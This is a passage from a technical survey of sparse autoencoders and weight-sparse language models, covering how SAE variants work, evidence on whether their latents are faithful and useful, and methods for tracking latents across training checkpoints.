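Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, descend from decades of research on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out. Where a VAE squeezes its input into a few latents, an SAE spreads an activation over a very large number of latents and allows only a few to be active. For an activation x with d entries and a dictionary of D latents, where D is much larger than d, it works as follows:

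1. The encoder computes one number per latent, a = W_enc x + b_enc.
2. A sparse activation function S sets most of these numbers to zero, which gives the latent strengths f = S(a).
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, so x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the active latents' directions.
4. The loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², in some versions with a penalty on f. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases, and leaves the language model alone.

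Researchers work out afterwards what the latents mean, by reading the text on which each one is most active.

The main versions of the SAE differ in how they enforce sparsity. An L1 SAE uses S(a) = ReLU(a), which sets negative numbers to zero, and adds λ · Σ fᵢ to the loss. It also needs a control on the length of the decoder's columns, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long. The L1 penalty grows with the strength of each active latent, so active latents come out too weak.

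A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Every token then gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term.

A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θᵢ for each latent. The strength fᵢ equals the full aᵢ if aᵢ is above θᵢ and zero otherwise, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. The loss includes λ times this number. Because the number changes in jumps, it has no useful slope, and training has to rely on an approximate gradient.

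### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features: French text as the direction (1, 0), legal text as (0, 1) and chess as (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the SAE has found these directions and uses them in both its encoder and decoder, with all biases at zero.

If a French text has the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 2 for French, 0 for legal text and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for chess. The 1.2 is interference. A plain ReLU would keep it and rebuild the activation as (2.72, 0.96). A TopK SAE with K = 1 or a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 1.5 keeps only the 2 for French and recovers (2, 0) exactly. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, the strength f for French that minimises (2 − f)² + 0.4f is 1.8, so an L1 SAE that found this optimum would activate the right latent, but at 90% of its true strength.

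A French legal text with French at strength 3 and legal text at strength 4 has the activation (3, 4). A text with only chess, at strength 5, has the same activation, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Sparsity favours the chess interpretation, which needs one latent instead of two and a total strength of 5 instead of 7. A better algorithm would not help, because the two texts produce the same vector. The language model's own later layers could not distinguish them either, unless they got the information from somewhere else.

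Looking for the decomposition with the fewest latents doesn't always give a single answer either. The activation (2, 1) could be French at 2 and legal text at 1, or French and chess at 1.25 each, and both use two latents. An L1 penalty would favour the version with chess, because its total strength is 2.5 instead of 3.

Korznikov and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis as the claim that any activation has a unique sparse decomposition. The example shows that this can't be true of every set of directions. Collisions should be much rarer in thousands of dimensions, where most directions are nearly perpendicular, but related features may still point in similar directions and occur together.

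### Sparsity and linearity in place of labels

An SAE gets around the theorem of Locatello and colleagues by assuming that few features are active at once and that the activation is a weighted sum of their directions. If an input has one feature active at strength 3, rotating the latents by 45 degrees means that the input needs two latents, each with a strength of about 2.1 (ignoring the sign). Preferring few active latents therefore rules out this rotation.

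The longer version of the argument, which converts factors to percentiles, still works for sparse factors that have a density. But those conversions are nonlinear, and an SAE's decoder can only form linear combinations of directions, so linearity rules out the nonlinear alternatives.

Both assumptions could be false for a language model. Some features may usually occur together, and the model may store others along a curve. An SAE returns a list of latents whether or not the assumptions hold, so the list is not evidence for them.

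Even when these assumptions hold, they may not be sufficient, because they make recovery possible in principle but training still has to find the right directions. In the sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, the output of each feed-forward layer is a sum of eight known directions. They fitted an SAE to one of these layers and gave it the correct number of latents and of active latents. On average, the cosine between a true direction and the closest latent was only 0.465. A transcoder, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

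### Forcing most weights to zero

Another approach is to train the language model itself so that its parts stay separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero. A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, but in these models it has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Having so few connections discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

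The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. A milder limit on activations keeps about one in four.

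Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of the circuit that a model needs for a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and did the following for each one:

1. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the network's running sum.
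2. They fixed every switched-off node at its average value over the pre-training text.
3. An optimiser set the switches to make both the task loss and the number of active nodes small. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, roughly a probability of 86% for the right answer.
4. They counted the edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

The reported size is the geometric mean over the tasks, which stops one huge circuit from dominating. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

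Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar pre-training loss. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, which shows that the rest of the network could not easily compensate for their loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early feed-forward layer produces two signals from the opening mark. One detects any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

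A circuit for nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a small edge count, because the researchers used the circuit to find a failure they had not already measured.

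Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of equal ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, a larger network is more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

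### Whether the small circuits are real

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with three English tasks and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The advantage was clear on two tasks and weaker on the third. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, while the sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10. A search over thousands of switches can apparently assemble a circuit for something the model does not do.

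Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the answer by using the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they had left out the method the model used.

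Drori concludes that the pruning is flawed and that these results are only weak evidence about sparse training itself. That seems right, though it makes the 16-fold figure harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues applied the same pruning to sparse and dense models, but its flaws may not affect both equally. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. A commenter on the post suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unwanted nodes, so that pruning can't rely on errors that happen to cancel.

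Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing where the weight matters. They then restored the weight only in the places the program selected. They counted a description as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The description also had to work on ten samples of new text.

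| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | the Pile | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. It supports the claim that sparse training makes the parts of a network more readable, and it doesn't depend on the disputed circuits. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some unexplained weights may depend on meaning or long context, which the short programs could not express.

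### Sparse activations and concept layers

Limiting the number of active neurons seems to be much cheaper than removing weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small transformers on children's stories, with feed-forward layers of different widths and different limits K on active neurons. The loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the feed-forward layer relative to the rest of the network. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. Their main model has 8 active neurons and a loss similar to that of a dense model with an eighth as many feed-forward neurons.

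To score the neurons, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons from the text that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new snippets would activate the neuron. It guessed right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the dense model of similar loss, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% for random guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's prediction. But each circuit only had to explain one prompt, which is easier than explaining a whole task.

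The largest of these designs, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, uses a concept layer (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model must express its internal state in terms of named concepts just before the readout. An unlabelled channel carries whatever the concepts miss. The readout adds up the contributions of the concepts and this channel, so the score of each possible token splits exactly into those contributions, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept directly.

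Guide Labs built a system that extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and then used them to label more than a trillion tokens, rather than leaving the model to discover the concepts itself. These labels provide the supervision that is absent from the setting of Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

The concept layer seems to reduce capability only modestly. In matched training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computation, it imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, but this is weaker evidence than the matched runs because those models also differ in their data and training recipes. Using the company's own metrics, Madsen and colleagues also found that larger models made more of their predictions through the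 named concepts.

The fixed list of 33,000 concepts is a drawback for studying what pre-training teaches. Anything a model learns that is not on the list ends up in the unlabelled channel, which is where the most surprising discoveries would be. Steerling-8B also learns by filling in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, although the matched runs included next-token models.

### Do these models learn what ordinary models learn?

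Gao and colleagues found some evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. The same tokens tend to be hard for both, and the correlation is about as high as it is between dense models trained with different seeds. Dense models also shared the weakness with long lists. But two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so the researchers looked for a more direct connection.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translation networks, called bridges, between the two at every layer. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model write a colon, had a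 weaker effect. These results show that an interpretable part of the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses. However, the test covered only two tasks and four-layer models, and the training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one.

Attention can also be made sparse after pre-training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this while keeping the model's original loss, and the computation for a task then concentrates in a few heads and connections. The resulting circuits describe the altered model and may differ from the original's, because post-training may have reorganised its computation.

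Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what a sparse model should match. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, analyzes how a one-layer transformer completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Even in a model this small, it is unclear which weights are useful and which add noise that the network tolerates. A sparse model might lack some of a dense model's connections because they never mattered, or because it solves the problem differently.

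Sparse models are even weaker evidence about the order in which ordinary models learn. Gao and colleagues gave their models a dense table of word-pair statistics so that the sparse weights would not have to memorise them, but word pairs are among the first things ordinary models learn. Their networks also start dense and lose connections during training, unlike ordinary networks. Korznikov and colleagues released checkpoints of their sparse transformers at every tenth of training, but the first trained checkpoint comes after about 490 million tokens, when the early stages based on word frequency are probably over.

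## Do disentangled latents make a model easier to understand?

Weight-sparse models may not learn what ordinary models learn, so most researchers studying an ordinary model fit an SAE to its activations instead. They judge the SAE's latents mostly by how well the latents reconstruct the activations, how well a short description predicts when each latent is active, how well a few latents detect a known concept, and how well changing some latents edits a single fact without affecting others.

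### What the usual tests measure

The standard measure of reconstruction is

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

where x is an activation and x̂ is the SAE's version of it. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and returning the average activation every time scores 0. Researchers also run the language model on the reconstructions to see how much its loss rises. If the loss goes from 3.0 to 3.2 with reconstructions, and to 10 when zeros replace the activations, the SAE does about 3% of the damage that zeros do.

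Both measures show how much information the whole dictionary preserves, but not whether it divides that information correctly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a French legal text and a chess text had the same activation. An SAE that encoded one text as the other would still reconstruct that activation perfectly.

Automated explanation scores work much as they did for the sparse transformer's neurons. A language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, then uses only that description to predict where else the latent is active. A high score means that the description captures when the latent is active, but it doesn't show that the network uses the latent for anything.

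Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, point out that an average of these scores can also be misleading. Suppose a hypothetical SAE has 100,000 latents. Of these, 98,000 each respond to one rare word pair and score 0.95, while the other 2,000 are active on every token, score 0.5 and do nearly all the reconstruction. The average score is 0.94. But if each of the 98,000 rarely active latents is active on one token in 10,000, a typical token activates about 10 of them and all 2,000 of the others. Weighted by how often each latent is active, the average is 0.50.

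In sparse probing, researchers start with a known concept, such as the language of a text or the topic of a news story. They find the one or few latents whose mean activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and train a linear classifier on only those. If the dictionary has one latent for the concept, that latent should be enough to classify the texts. The weakness of this test is that researchers choose from tens of thousands of latents, and some will match almost any concept by chance.

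Causal editing is more demanding because it changes the network's computation. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, with at least four attributes for each kind. Suppose some latents supposedly encode a city's continent. The researchers run the model on a prompt about Paris and give those latents the values they have in a sentence about Tokyo. "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute as intended, the isolation score is the share of other attributes that survive, and

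disentanglement = ½ (cause + isolation).

An edit that changed nothing would get about 50% by this formula, because the benchmark focuses on prompts that the model already answers correctly. In Llama 2 7B, an SAE scored 48.6% on entities not used for fitting and 46.8% on new prompts, so its edits were no better on average than leaving the model unchanged. A supervised method trained on examples of the desired edits scored 60.1% and 65.6%. The SAE was a small early one with 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty, and later SAEs have done better.

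A perfect score may be impossible for any dictionary, because the model may not store some attributes separately. None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated.

### Good scores from random networks

A test of learned features should give a low score when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted TopK SAEs to the trained models and to three random versions of each:

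- the step-0 checkpoint, which holds the weights from before training;
- a version with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the trained matrix;
- a version with the same noise but with the trained token vectors and readout left in place.

As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector at every position, so even two instances of the same word got unrelated vectors.

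A language model then explained 100 latents from each SAE and judged whether highlighted tokens activated them. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. However, the random networks did worse in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one with single-layer transformers and one with chess, in which trained networks clearly beat random ones.

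The control result may arise because a random network preserves some of the sparse structure of language. The network still gives each word a consistent vector, and most words are rare, so an SAE can find a latent for "serendipitous" even if the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may also make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

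Training did make a difference on one measure, the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later latents were more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

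Entropy is only a rough sign of abstractness. It was also high in the control, where latents responded to no particular word. A latent with both high entropy and a good explanation is a better candidate for something the network learned. A good explanation alone is not enough to show that the network learned the latent, which matters for studies of training because some crosscoder latents are already present at initialisation.

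### Planted features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot check directly whether an SAE has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead made artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set the average number of active latents to match the average number of features in an activation.

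They compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with two other types. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latent activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in a hierarchy. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

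In real text, some features are far more common than others. In a second version of the experiment, the most common features could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. They found the most common features and missed almost all the others.

An SAE can therefore have a fairly high explained variance and still miss most of the features. It is less clear how often this happens in a language model. The planted features may have interfered with one another more than real ones do, because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.08, nearly five times the figure for a layer with 2,304 dimensions. But the planted features also occurred independently, which presumably made them easier to separate than correlated features would be. Korznikov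 and colleagues also tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK SAEs and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other types of SAE.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues then fitted SAEs with 73,728 latents to real activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them with partly random SAEs. A frozen decoder keeps each latent's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when to activate the latent. A frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

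The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12, with an average of 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

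The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, which scores 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the other three baseline scores come from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline achieves all four.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction will practically never have a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature. But a direction can be useful without being that close. If r is the random start and f is a feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine of 0.8 with r, which satisfies the limit, and 0.6 with f. The encoder can also learn freely. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31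 with such a feature, the SAE scored 0.691 for explained variance, 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing.

The baselines with more randomness perform poorly on some tests. The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.554 is barely above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had explanation scores above 0.7. Across all the layers and models tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. The editing scores are not very informative in two of the three layers tested, because even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there.

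The experiment shows that a score of 0.69 on probing or 0.87 on explanations is weak evidence that an SAE has learned features, since a partly random dictionary can get the same score. It doesn't show that training an SAE achieves nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

They are less convincing when they dismiss TopK's success with planted features as an artefact of the artificial setting. Their reason is that partly random TopK SAEs also come close to trained ones on real activations. But if these tests can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they also can't show that TopK fails to recover them in real models.

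### Comparisons with simpler methods

Testing whether SAEs help with a practical task also avoids the problem of unknown features. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, and the final test used jailbreaks absent from the training data. The researchers expected a classifier built on a few latents to ignore incidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new jailbreaks.

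An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No single latent matched it, even on the training data. A classifier with about 20 latents fitted the training data well but did noticeably worse on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for the new ones. The reconstruction had discarded information that mattered mainly for the new prompts. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

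Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that should favour SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and were also disappointed. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong, simple method for comparison.

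In the discussion of the DeepMind post, Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that probing does not test whether an SAE has decomposed activations well, because even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Another commenter added that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, so a latent could capture the model's concept accurately and still perform worse than an ordinary classifier. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

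Marks is right that the classifier results alone cannot show whether the decomposition is good. But his objection doesn't apply to the information lost in reconstruction, because an SAE is trained to preserve the activations.

SAEs have also done poorly at steering, where researchers strengthen a latent to make the model write about its concept. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a steered model responds to ordinary instructions. A language model then rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues found that even simple methods beat SAEs, and putting the concept in the prompt worked much better than either.

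Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that much of the problem lay in how the latents were chosen and labelled. They matched latents to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of using labels written by a language model. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. After filtering for effects on the output, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

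On several Stack Exchange forums, these latents scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but did worse than prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their published labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark. Removing the filter for output effects made only a modest difference, so latents that researchers had selected by what activates them mostly had a matching effect on what the model wrote.

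This is good evidence that some latents play the causal role their labels suggest, but not that typical latents do, because the method picks the best matches from a very large dictionary. The method also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The comparison with LoRA is approximate because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own set of concepts.

Two other studies also improved steering by choosing latents more carefully. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by how much they changed a model's confidence in particular tokens, which raised the ratings of all three models tested. The relative gains were largest in the smallest model.

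*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a method for selecting latents based on both what activates them and how they affect the output. The method raised the average AxBench rating by 23% over using all the latents, but from a very low baseline of 0.14.

### What a dictionary misses or distorts

Even the fully trained SAE in the table above leaves about 15% of the variance unexplained. Some of this may be noise, but the harmful-intent probe shows that an SAE's error can also contain information about a concept people care about.

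Rare features are especially likely to be missing. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why with a simple model in which each feature is either present or absent and needs one latent. In this model, an SAE with N latents does best by covering the N most common features, and a larger SAE adds progressively rarer ones. A fact that appears in only a few documents would be among the last to get a latent.

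Some features take a range of values rather than being simply present or absent. For example, a network might represent compass directions as points on a circle. Researchers call this kind of shape a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the SAEs used many latents, each covering a short arc. Every extra latent reduced the loss a little, so a large SAE might use its latents on one common circle and leave none for rarer features.

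To see when this would happen, they assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

An SAE with ten times as many latents would find only 6.8 times as many features if α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, extra latents soon stopped helping and the problem disappeared.

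Sparsity can also distort the latents that an SAE does learn. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, alongside a latent for the word "short". The word "short" should activate both. But if the "short" latent's direction includes the starts-with-S direction, it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the SAE uses one fewer active latent. The starts-with-S latent then does not activate on "short", although it still activates on other words that start with S. This is called feature absorption. Someone who reads only the texts that most strongly activate the starts-with-S latent will not notice the gap, but a linear probe trained on words that start with S can reveal it.

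Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. A latent for "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which would be an improvement. It might instead split into latents that respond to particular words in any context. The number of latents for a concept therefore depends partly on dictionary size.

Attempts to make latents more readable can also introduce distortions. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have some latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens and are hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues largely eliminated these from JumpReLU SAEs by penalising frequent activity, which made reconstruction slightly worse. A commenter objected that the network might really have features that are active that often, in which case breaking them up would improve the explanation scores but make the decomposition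 less accurate. The researchers agreed that this was plausible.

### Disagreement between seeds

If SAEs recovered a fixed set of features, two SAEs fitted to the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

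Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with different seeds, shared 42% of their latents. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Training more SAEs on the Pythia layer only slowly reduced the share of latents that had no match in another SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

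The unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but many were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had an explanation score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. So the SAEs may have learned different features from a larger set, or they may have divided up the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a useful decomposition, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

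Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with one another more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. But TopK SAEs were the best at recovering planted features, which is evidence against using agreement as a test of truth. SAEs might also agree because they share the same bias. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good performance does not guarantee agreement.

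Comparing separately trained SAEs could mislead researchers who study training. If they fitted separate SAEs to two checkpoints of Pythia-160M, more than half of the latents could differ even if the model had learned nothing in between.

### Latents as hypotheses

SAEs have a better record when researchers use them to suggest ideas that they can check another way. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions. An ordinary probe would have learned this irrelevant difference without anyone noticing, so the researchers removed it from the data before comparing the methods. Their results therefore understate how useful the SAE was, although Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler tools to find similar flaws in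 datasets.

Marks describes a use that depends more directly on people understanding the latents. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They identified the latents for gender and removed them, without needing any data in which gender and profession were unrelated. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

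Barez and colleagues recommend three checks to confirm that a latent matters to the model's behavior. For a latent that supposedly represents French, switching it off should make the model worse at producing French, activating it alone should produce French, and neither change should have much effect on anything else. A latent that matters can still fail the first check, because the model may represent the same concept in several places.

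The evidence supports calling SAEs more interpretable in the sense that they break activations into pieces that people can often describe, and some of those pieces affect the output as their descriptions suggest. This is not enough evidence to treat an SAE's dictionary as the model's own list of concepts. Researchers also need to compare a readable latent with what an SAE finds in an untrained network before they can count it as something the model learned.

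## Matching latents across checkpoints

To find out whether and when training produced a latent, researchers have to find the same latent at other checkpoints. The numbering of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 512 in one SAE has no connection with latent 512 in another. SAEs fitted with different seeds also don't learn exactly the same set of latents, so some latents may have no counterpart.

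Training can also change the direction in which a network represents a property. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents plural nouns as (1, 0) at step 1,000 and as (0, 1) at step 10,000, and that later layers have adjusted to the change. The two directions have a cosine of 0, so comparing them would suggest that the model lost one feature and gained another, even though it could tell plurals from singulars throughout. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that most latents' directions before about step 1,000 of Pythia's training were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterwards.

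Two latents could count as the same because they point in the same direction, are active on the same tokens, or affect the output in the same way. Methods for following latents through training differ mainly in which of these they hold fixed.

### Matching separate dictionaries

The most direct method is to fit an SAE to each checkpoint and match the latents afterwards:

1. Fit the SAEs separately, using the same text for each.
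2. Give every pair of latents from neighbouring checkpoints a similarity score. This can be the cosine between their decoder directions or the correlation between their strengths on the same tokens.
3. Choose the pairing with the highest total score, and drop pairs that fall below a threshold.
4. Join the pairs into chains that run through training.

Matching by activity would solve the plural example. If the latent's strengths on "cats", "cat", "dogs" and "dog" are 3, 0, 2 and 0 at the first checkpoint and 6, 0, 4 and 0 at the second, the correlation is 1 even though the directions are perpendicular. But this method could also pair a latent for plural nouns with one for words ending in "s", since the two are active on many of the same tokens. Errors also add up over a chain of matches. If each match has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 matches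 in a chain are right is only 36%.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries of latents instead of matching individual ones. They fitted an SAE with 32,768 latents to each of six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model and measured what share of the latents responded mainly to English, mainly to Japanese or to both. They also sorted the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand into those that responded to a single token and those that responded to a broader concept. This method can show that concept latents become more common, but not whether a particular one developed from a single-token latent.

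### Starting each SAE from the previous one

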